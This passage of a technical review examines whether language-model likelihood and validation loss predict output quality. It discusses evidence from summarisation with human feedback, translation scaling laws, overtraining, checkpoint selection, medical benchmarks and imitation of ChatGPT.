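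Stiennon and colleagues attribute the gap partly to likelihood not distinguishing important errors from unimportant ones. In one post, a woman with two jobs forgot to tell one boss about her hours at the other, and so got no shifts that week. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model wrote that she had been "scheduled for the wrong week". A labeler gave this summary 3 out of 7 overall, partly for what it left out, and gave the poster's own summary 6. The mistake takes up only a few tokens, and a harmless choice between synonyms can lower the likelihood just as much. A reward model scores the whole summary, so it can learn to give a much lower score because of a few words. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

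Likelihood also rewards a model for imitating poor examples, because the training objective treats every human summary as a target, including careless ones. A model that matched the posters' distribution perfectly and sampled from it would win only half of the comparisons with their summaries, so better imitation alone could not raise its win rate to 61%.

News articles show more clearly how bad the examples can be. In the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a standard benchmark for summarisation, the reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published with each article. Labelers rated these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average, and rated the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Much of that difference comes from length, but the first three sentences would still score higher, at about 5.68, if they were as short as the highlights.

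The researchers checked the labelers' judgements on a sample of 143 articles. In 20 of these, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Thirteen of the 20 highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. A model given only the article has no source for such details, so if it learns to include them, it has to invent them. Learning to do so can still improve the likelihood it assigns to real highlights, because they also contain extra details.

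A model trained on likelihood can still produce better text than its examples. T5, a Google model finetuned on the same highlights, scored 5.92 with a decoding method that searches for high-probability text. Such decoding leaves out many of the odd choices that individual writers make, and T5 also copied far more from the article than the highlights did. Stiennon and colleagues finetuned their own 6.7-billion-parameter model on the highlights, and it scored 5.4, slightly below the highlights themselves. Quality therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the fit to the data, and the limit of one half applies only to a model that samples from the distribution it has learned.

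Teacher forcing is another possible cause, since it does not prepare the model for its own early mistakes, which can lead to later ones. Stiennon and colleagues cite all these causes to motivate their method, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Whether the more probable summary is the better one

Likelihood can also be used to compare finished texts. Given two summaries of a post, we can check whether labelers prefer the one with the higher probability under a supervised model. This differs from validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts human summaries. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which several measures agreed with a labeler, for pairs sampled from three different models. Random guessing would agree with the labeler 50% of the time.

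| Measure | Pairs from 1.3B supervised | Pairs from 6.7B supervised | Pairs from 6.7B feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| A second labeler | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |

ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. The standard errors are at most 2.2 points, except for the second labeler, where they reach 5.9.

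Log-probability was somewhat useful for predicting which of the weakest model's summaries labelers preferred, but no use for the best model's. The comparisons in the last column are harder to judge by any method, since two labelers agreed only 60% of the time, but the reward model still did well above chance on them. The failure is partly due to length, because log-probability was higher for the shorter summary in roughly seven pairs out of ten, while labelers slightly preferred the longer one. A per-token average, like Zhang and Wu's, would reduce this bias.

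A reward model is an imperfect measure too. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers increasingly strongly against an early reward model, labelers' ratings rose and then fell, and eventually summaries with higher rewards were worse. When they optimised for ROUGE instead, ratings peaked sooner and at a lower level. OpenAI later used the same reward-model method to train its InstructGPT assistants, for which likelihood and human preference favoured different checkpoints.

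### Translation loss and BLEU

In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) studied how the amount and kind of pretraining text affect translation after finetuning. They measured loss and output quality on the same finetuned models. Their main quality score was BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference. BLEU calculates the shares of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then multiplies the mean by a penalty if the translation is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100.

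They pretrained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of English with another language. Most runs lasted a million steps, or about 131 billion tokens, with no text repeated. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and finetuned them to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. Each checkpoint acts as a base model with a different amount of pretraining, so the experiment tests whether validation loss and BLEU rank these base models in the same order after finetuning.

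The loss on translations followed a power law in the number of pretraining tokens D:

L(D) = E + A / D^α

E is the part of the loss that more pretraining cannot remove, and A and α are constants fitted to each case. Each doubling of D divides the loss above E by 2^α. For translation into French after pretraining on English alone, the fitted α was 0.25 with 42 million tokens of translation data and 0.66 with 210 million, so each doubling removed about 16% of the loss above E with the smaller dataset and 37% with the larger.

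Where BLEU rose steadily, it followed a different law, with its own constants:

BLEU(D) = (log(A × D^α))^β

How well this law fitted depended on alignment, Isik and colleagues' term for how well the pretraining text matches the translation task. Their alignment score is 1 for an equal mixture of the source and target languages, 0.8 for the target language alone, 0.7 for the source language alone (always English), and 0 for text in neither language.

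With an equal mixture, BLEU and loss improved together on all three language pairs. For German with 6 million tokens of translation data, the fitted curve gives a BLEU of about 12 after 10 billion tokens of pretraining and about 19 after 131 billion. With 3 billion tokens of translation data, the same increase in pretraining raises BLEU only from about 30 to 32, and pretrained models did little or no better than models trained on the translations alone.

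The next table shows what happened to BLEU as pretraining increased, for German and French. The loss kept falling in every case.

| Pretraining text | Alignment score | Into German | Into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and the target language | 1 | Rises | Rises |
| Target language only | 0.8 | Rises | Rises |
| English only | 0.7 | Rises | Stalls or falls |
| Neither language | 0 | Rises | Stalls or falls |

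In the French cases where the logarithmic law broke down, BLEU followed it at first, then fluctuated or fell once pretraining passed a certain size. With English-only pretraining, BLEU departed from the law with both 42 million and 210 million tokens of translation data, and a smaller T5 with 770 million parameters showed a similar break. BLEU was also lower overall in these cases than with any pretraining text that included French. Someone looking only at the loss would have concluded that more English, German or Romanian text was steadily improving French translation.

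The alignment score doesn't predict where the breaks occur. Pretraining on French text alone, with a score of 0, was enough for steady gains in German, but pretraining on English text alone, with a score of 0.7, was not enough in French. English-only pretraining did work for Romanian. Isik and colleagues leave the explanation to future linguistic work. They advise finetuning several early checkpoints, fitting the law to the BLEU scores and treating a poor fit as a warning about the pretraining data.

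These results also limit an earlier proposal that BLEU grows exponentially as loss falls:

BLEU ≈ C × e^(−kL)

Under this formula, a lower loss always means a higher BLEU for a given language pair and vocabulary. The German results were consistent with this, but the French ones were not, and BLEU and loss sometimes rose together. Isik and colleagues note that *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* had already found signs of inconsistency between the two measures.

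### How far BLEU can be trusted

These results are evidence against likelihood as a measure of translation quality only if BLEU tracks that quality, and BLEU is a weak measure. It gives no credit for a correct word that the reference translator did not choose. A model could improve and still get a lower BLEU score because it switched to equally good wordings, and in that case the falling loss might be the better measure.

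Isik and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, which can give credit for a paraphrase. COMET scores rose steadily with well-aligned pretraining. With poorly aligned pretraining they fluctuated and sometimes fell, as BLEU scores did. BLEU's penalty for short translations never applied, so its drops came from fewer matching word sequences. These results make it unlikely that the fluctuations and drops are specific to BLEU, though COMET is itself an automatic score and cannot confirm this as human ratings could.

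ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and 50% on the feedback model's better summaries. If BLEU, also an overlap score, behaves similarly, it is least reliable for choosing between two good translations. The French breaks occurred among the weakest translators, where a fall in BLEU is more likely to reflect real errors.

### Better base models that are worse after finetuning

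Isik and colleagues' poorly aligned models gained little from more pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can harm the finetuned model even when it keeps improving the base model. They took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They finetuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of assistant conversations, and tuned the learning rate separately for each one.

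The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before finetuning, but worse afterwards. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. With finetuning on images and text, the score on the new task did not drop with longer pretraining, but performance on some older tasks did.

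OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. It may not have reached the point where the decline begins, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model. A common rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on 20 tokens per parameter.

The OLMo checkpoints came from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate. To separate these two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights or finetuned the models on mathematics, code and other tasks. For a fixed amount of noise or a fixed finetuning learning rate, these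 changes raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, the improvement in the base model outweighed this increase. Beyond some point, further pretraining led to higher perplexity after the noise or finetuning.

A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. After it has learned the n-th feature, of strength σₙ, they add noise of size γ to its weights, which form matrices of dimension d. Learning that last feature changes the expected loss after the noise by at least

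(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

When σₙ is smaller than 2dγ², this is positive, and learning the feature makes the noisy network worse. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5 and the features have strengths 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. Learning either of the two weakest features still improves the network without noise, but makes the noisy network worse. The noise disturbs the part of the network that stores a feature, and for a weak feature the harm from this is greater than the benefit of learning the feature.

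Tuning the finetuning learning rate removed the problem in only some of the small-model experiments. With tuned rates, perplexity on web text still eventually worsened after finetuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks. On two classification tasks, perplexity on the finetuning task itself also worsened. Measuring likelihood after finetuning would therefore have detected the damage. The base model's likelihood was the unreliable measure here, as in Yang and Park's experiment with city locations.

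### What the learning rate explains

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the cause of this growing sensitivity. They finetuned four base models of about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates, then compared them at the same training loss on the assistant conversations. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. This is a case of underspecification, because models with the same training loss kept different amounts of their earlier ability depending on the learning rate.

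They explain the difference by the effect of a single update. Along each step, the model's internal representations turned away from the base model's by an angle roughly proportional to the step's size, but each further increase in step size lowered the loss by less. Halving a step therefore halves the angle but keeps at least half of the fall in loss, so many small steps can reach the same loss with less change to the representations.

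The same reasoning applies to pretraining through sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. In simple gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η, so a lower rate allows a sharper model. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in large models by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B were trained with a constant learning rate that was lowered only near the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat for most of pretraining and rose steeply once the rate came down. In SmolLM3, forgetting after finetuning jumped at the same point.

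On this account, OLMo-1B declined because its learning rate fell, and not just because of the extra 700 billion tokens. A developer might therefore be able to pretrain for longer without the harm by keeping the learning rate higher, which limits what the original result implies. But a difference in final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the small models of Springer and colleagues also declined, and the learning rate fell to zero in all of them. Longer runs did spend more steps at low rates, which may reconcile the two findings.

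The evidence that lower learning rates cause the damage is incomplete. Rofin and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Contrary to their prediction, sharpness developed similarly in both runs. They suspect the run was too short, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed it. Most of their experiments also used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and they compared models by training loss, so the results don't show which learning rate gives the best assistant. They advise using the lowest finetuning rate that does not hurt performance on the new task. Zhang and Wu's comparison of three learning rates on biomedical abstracts fits this advice.

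## Training assistants: choosing a checkpoint by validation loss or by judged answers

A finetuning run saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and the developer chooses one to keep. A common rule is to keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Once that loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting, which means it keeps learning its training examples but predicts new ones less well. However, developers of assistants noticed early on that overfitted models could give better answers.

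### Early reports from InstructGPT and LIMA

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that they finetuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on responses that labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. The models began to overfit after the first epoch, but more training raised both their reward-model scores and the labelers' ratings. The researchers chose their final supervised models by reward-model score because they had found that it predicted human preference better than validation loss did. They give no figures for how far reward-model score and validation loss disagreed.

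Ouyang and colleagues still used loss for some decisions. They gave the models that went on to reinforcement learning only 2 epochs of supervised finetuning, and picked the learning rate for this stage that gave a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, finetuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 curated prompts and responses to test whether finetuning mainly teaches style. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rose during training, but so did the quality of the model's answers, which ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. The researchers had no automatic measure they trusted, so they trained for 15 epochs and used 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and the tenth.

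This is weaker evidence against perplexity than it first appears. Perplexity and quality both rose during training, and any two quantities that do so will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The held-out text was also unlike most of the training data. Only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, while the rest were how-to articles, stories, standard language tasks and answers the researchers wrote. A model that learns to fit this mixture can get worse at predicting Stack Exchange text without overfitting.

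### How loss can rise while answers improve

One reason validation loss can rise while answers improve is that the model grows more confident. In an invented example, only two words of a response affect the loss. Writers use either of two synonyms equally often for the first, and only one word is right for the second. After one epoch, the model gives each synonym a probability of 0.5 and the right word 0.8. After eight epochs, it gives one synonym 0.98, the other 0.02, and the right word 0.97.

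| | After 1 epoch | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the synonym (nats) | 0.69 | 1.97 |
| Loss on the right word (nats) | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Total (nats) | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| Chance that a sampled answer is right | 80% | 97% |

The total loss more than doubles because, for half of the choices between synonyms, the model now confidently predicts the word the writer didn't use. No user would mind this, and the sampled answers are right more often.

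Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because overfitting can also improve greedy text, which would not change if the model only became more confident in the tokens that were already most probable. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a very small set of samples until the training loss was close to zero. Greedy text from these models was less repetitive, and over long passages people preferred it to text sampled at random from the more probable tokens.

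In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the role of confidence by using temperature scaling, which sharpens all of a model's predictions by the same factor, to match the confidence of a model trained in this way. This did not reproduce the trained model's gain in diversity. Training had also changed which tokens ranked highest, in ways that depended on the context.

### Learning rates, batch sizes and model families

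In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) give the fullest comparison of loss with judged answers. They work at Baseten, which sells model training, and they used datasets from four of its customers, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. Each dataset had its own judge, built with the customer. For example, the leasing judge checked for critical errors, and the docs judge graded writing and markup.

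O'Neill and colleagues built the training examples with the same judges. A model drafted an output, the judge graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. Only outputs that passed went into the dataset. A finetuned model that imitates these examples well should therefore produce outputs that pass, which makes this a favourable setting for likelihood. The team acknowledges that the judge is not independent of the training objective.

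For the main comparison, they finetuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples for one epoch. They used full and low-rank finetuning and varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update), which gave 224 models. Each model answered 200 held-out prompts from its own task, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers under the task's criteria. They left out four models because too many of their answers ran on without ending.

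They summarised the results with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same runs. Rank n runs from lowest to highest loss and again from lowest to highest score, and let d be the difference between a run's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between loss and score is −1 if a run with lower loss always has a higher score, and around 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. Suppose five runs are listed in order of increasing loss, and their scores are ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Score ranks of 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 give a correlation of −0.9. Ranks of 5, 1, 4, 3, 2 and 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 both give −0.4, but a developer who kept the run with the lowest loss would get the best model in the first case and the second worst in the other. With a correlation of −0.9, that run would always be the best or second best.

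With the model and finetuning method fixed, and losses and scores standardised within each dataset, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.38 for full finetuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for low-rank finetuning of the same model. Lower loss therefore went with better answers. On two of the four datasets, loss and score were almost unrelated for full finetuning of Qwen3-8B (+0.13), but each of these datasets had only eight runs, and their losses were very close together.

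These figures depend on the range of settings tested. The study's low-rank runs covered a hundredfold range of learning rates, and a setting that is clearly too high or too low tends to spoil both the loss and the answers. Loss seems useful for ruling out such settings, but the evidence that it can be used to choose between two well-tuned runs is weaker.

Loss was a poor guide to answer quality across model families. The comparison covered nine base models before finetuning, six from Qwen3 and three from Llama. Within each family, models with a lower loss on the reference answers scored better on every dataset, though larger models tended to do better on both measures. With the two families pooled, the correlation between loss and score shrank to −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models predicted the reference text better than Qwen models of similar size but gave answers that the judge scored lower.

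Part of the difficulty may come from measuring loss per token, because the two model families divide text into different tokens. The average response in the support dataset is 167 tokens for Qwen3 and 129 for Llama. If both models gave such a response the same total probability, Llama's loss per token would be 29% higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but a model that predicts the reference answers better could still write worse answers.

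### More epochs

O'Neill and colleagues also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models, and a smaller Qwen3 model, for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs on the same 5,000 examples. Each length was a separate run with its own full learning-rate decay. In every combination of model, method and task they ran, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks.

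The judged scores did not get worse as validation loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues say in one place that the scores held steady or rose through eight epochs, and in another that they did not improve after two. The safest reading is that the extra epochs did little harm to task performance and sometimes improved it. Early stopping on validation loss would have ended training at about two epochs, though the judge rated the eight-epoch model at least as highly.

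This is compatible with the correlations from the 224 runs. Those models saw each example only once, so they could not overfit through repetition. Their losses differed mostly because some learning rates and batch sizes let them learn the task better than others. After the second or third pass, a model has learned most of what it can about the task from the examples, and the rise in loss probably comes largely from overconfidence, as in the synonym example. A developer could reasonably choose a learning rate by loss in one-epoch runs and then choose the number of epochs by judged answers.

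The extra epochs did make the models worse in ways that neither the validation loss nor the task judge measured. In about half of the combinations, scores fell with more epochs on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. For full finetuning of Qwen3-8B on the support data, the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the base model. On the extraction tasks, the IFEval score was already low and stayed low. Finetuning also lowered scores on the other three customers' tasks by 0.05 to 0.44.

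Models with similar losses can keep different amounts of general ability, as Rofin and colleagues also found. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with a run in which the rate fell over time. The two models had nearly the same validation loss (0.13 and 0.14), but the constant-rate model scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the other, and was also worse at the task itself.

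A comparison of two optimisers, the algorithms that use the loss to update the weights, supports the same conclusion. The newer Muon and the standard AdamW, each at its best learning rate, reached validation losses within 0.012 nats of each other on every dataset and received similar scores from the task judges. But Muon scored higher on IFEval for all four datasets, by an average of 0.09. Each combination of optimiser and dataset had only one model, so a different seed might change the size of this gap.

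### Fresh examples or repeated passes

If the loss rises after two epochs, a developer can stop there or collect more examples. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples instead of repeating 5,000, keeping the total number of example passes the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. Even with the larger datasets, four epochs never gave a lower loss than the better of one or two.

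The evidence that fresh examples gave better answers is less clear. The judges scored only 50 answers per model in these larger runs, and the scores were noisy and sometimes highest after four epochs. IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in 10 of 12 cases, which is a clearer reason to limit repetition.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that repeating training examples can greatly improve answers. They finetuned base models on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, using one example per update. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. The scores are average accuracy in per cent on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

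| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its accuracy by training for more epochs on a sixteenth of the examples, although its validation loss rose substantially as the epochs increased. The learning rate cannot explain this advantage, because Kopiczko and colleagues tuned it for a single epoch on the largest dataset. However, Qwen3-4B was most accurate at 8 epochs and had lost more than half of that accuracy by 128.

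Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish answers. The Olmo3 models finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, but about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer earns no credit, however good its reasoning. The tokens that end a solution are a tiny share of the thousands in it, so learning to produce them hardly changes the loss.

The examples did not need to be correct. In a smaller experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions with either right or wrong final answers. Accuracy on GPQA was 29.3% with the wrong solutions and 23.4% with the right ones, and accuracy was similar on the two AIME exams. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so contained more useful attempts. They also suggest that finetuning brings out abilities the base model already has, which would explain why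 a few hundred examples can suffice.

Instead of validation loss, they propose tracking the share of training tokens that match the model's most probable prediction. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where this share approached 100%, though in Qwen3-4B it had already begun to fall when the share reached 99.9%. The rule needs no separate test set, but it helps decide only when to stop repeating the examples, not how many to use.

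In both studies, validation loss favours fresh examples, and their conclusions differ mainly because one compared losses and the other compared answers. The studies also tested forgetting differently. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates the same and found less forgetting on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with many passes over 200 examples than with fresh ones. In the main epoch comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, more epochs meant more updates, so the models that forgot more had also trained for longer.

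### What selection by loss costs

Choosing by validation loss can also give the wrong checkpoint for tasks that take several steps. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examined 11 runs that finetuned agents to imitate a stronger model. Validation loss was lowest at the end of the first epoch in 10 of the runs, but the best checkpoint on development tasks came from the third epoch or later in all 11. Stopping at the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points (median 3.9).

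The checkpoint that scores best on a set of questions does so partly by luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, therefore chose checkpoints on one set of questions and scored them on another. They finetuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run, and compared three selection rules with keeping the last checkpoint. The first rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and the second picks the one with the most correct answers on the validation questions. The third, the agreement rule, picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints, so it needs no reference answers.

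The table gives the difference in accuracy from the last checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The final column comes from a separate test with a larger set of validation questions.

| Rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense questions, 12 runs | GSM8K, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to 1.36) |
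| Most correct answers | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
| Most agreement | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |

In the mathematics and commonsense runs, choosing a checkpoint by validation loss gave lower accuracy than using the last checkpoint. The difference was under one point, much smaller than for the agents, and on GSM8K the comparison was inconclusive. Choosing by generated answers avoided this drop in accuracy but did not clearly beat the last checkpoint. A study that compares its own rule only with selection by loss could therefore report a gain that a developer would also get by using the last checkpoint.

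Chang and colleagues also measured how much luck contributes to the best checkpoint's lead. When they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. The agent figures are probably somewhat inflated in the same way, because the same development tasks were used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its lead. Luck is unlikely to explain why all 11 runs favoured a later epoch.

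### A collapse on medical questions

The largest disagreement between loss and judged answers comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians annotated the conversations, and each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen3-32B on the "ideal completions" that the benchmark supplies for most conversations. They trained for three epochs on the 4,000 easier conversations and tested on the other 1,000, known as HealthBench Hard.

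A grading model decides which criteria a reply meets. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. Ye and colleagues give the calculation that they modelled on the benchmark's own scoring:

score = (sum of points for the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available)

Negative totals count as 0. For example, a reply that meets criteria worth 6 of 20 possible points but commits a fault worth −8 totals −2, so it scores 0. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that the replies had no merit.

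The base model scored 0.1988 on HealthBench Hard, while the finetuned checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.0004. Both models replied without writing out any reasoning first, and Kimi-K2-Instruct graded both. When Kimi-K2-Instruct and GPT-4.1 both graded Qwen3-32B in another test, Kimi-K2-Instruct gave the higher score, so harsh grading does not explain the result.

Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to finetuning on replies that contain no reasoning. Alternatively, the ideal completions themselves may score poorly, for instance because they are brief and the criteria reward completeness. Reinforcement learning on the same 4,000 conversations, with the criteria as the reward, raised the GPT-4.1 score from 0.147 to 0.446, and the replies grew longer until they reached the length limit. This is consistent with the benchmark rewarding long replies. Scoring the ideal completions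 under the same criteria would show whether the model scored poorly because it imitated poor completions or because it failed to imitate good ones.

The result comes from one run of one model, and the reported details don't quite agree. Ye and colleagues say that validation loss rose after one epoch and that the checkpoint with the lowest loss came after 200 steps. But with 4,000 examples in batches of 64, an epoch has about 63 steps and the whole run has fewer than 190, so it is unclear which checkpoint they scored. They also don't compare it with other checkpoints from the run, so the result doesn't show that a different choice would have done better. It does show that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can be far worse than the model the developer started with.

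### When loss is a sound basis for selection

Loss is a reasonable way to choose a learning rate or batch size when the runs share a base model, dataset, finetuning method and number of epochs, and when the target answers satisfy the judge's criteria. The customer datasets met the last condition because of how they were built. For other data, a developer can check this condition before training by giving the judge the target answers alongside the base model's answers to the same prompts. If the targets score lower, a falling loss may mean the model is learning to give worse answers.

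Developers need to judge generated answers as well as loss when deciding how many epochs to train for, which model family to use or whether to finetune at all. They also need a fair number of answers. A pass rate measured on 50 prompts, the number used for LIMA, has a standard error of up to 7 points, but the best and worst checkpoints in the runs of Chang and colleagues typically differed by 3.5. If the test set is too small to detect such differences, the last checkpoint of a planned run is a sensible default. Developers who plan to continue with reinforcement learning may prefer a checkpoint that solves more problems at least once in many attempts, even if it does no better on a single attempt.

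## Imitating a stronger model: what more imitation data improves

Developers often finetune a model (the student) on answers from a stronger model (the teacher), which cost less than answers from people. Researchers call this imitation or distillation. A student that matched its teacher's text perfectly would also have the teacher's abilities, but in practice the match is only partial, and early experiments found that students learned the teacher's style much sooner than its knowledge.

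### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In early 2023, several groups finetuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models performed almost as well as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims. Its models are now obsolete and the study is mainly of historical interest, but few others have compared human ratings with benchmarks so directly.

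*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* finetuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of data. The data came from about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. Crowd workers then compared the finetuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the finetuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

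These ratings soon levelled off as the imitation data grew. On MMLU, HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia), more data brought no improvement over the base model and sometimes made performance worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | No finetuning | General ChatGPT conversations | Short factual questions |
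|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The last column shows results for a separate dataset of about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the benchmark. Finetuning on it closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while finetuning on the much larger general dataset widened the gap.

Some of these differences may come from answer format. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a student that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points even when its facts are correct. Training on short answers teaches the expected format. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks. But the students made no gains on MMLU either, which is multiple choice.

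Benchmark scores and ratings both rose steadily as the base model grew from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, though the smallest was a GPT-2 model and so also differed from the others in its pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

### Why raters took style for competence

The students came to resemble ChatGPT in ways a reader notices at once. The next table compares their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers with each other, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

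| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does (%) | 13 | 50 | 67 | 81 | 83 |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does (%) | 2 | 40 | 42 | 48 | 55 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 57 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

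Likelihood training rewards this kind of resemblance, as it did with the style of biomedical abstracts.

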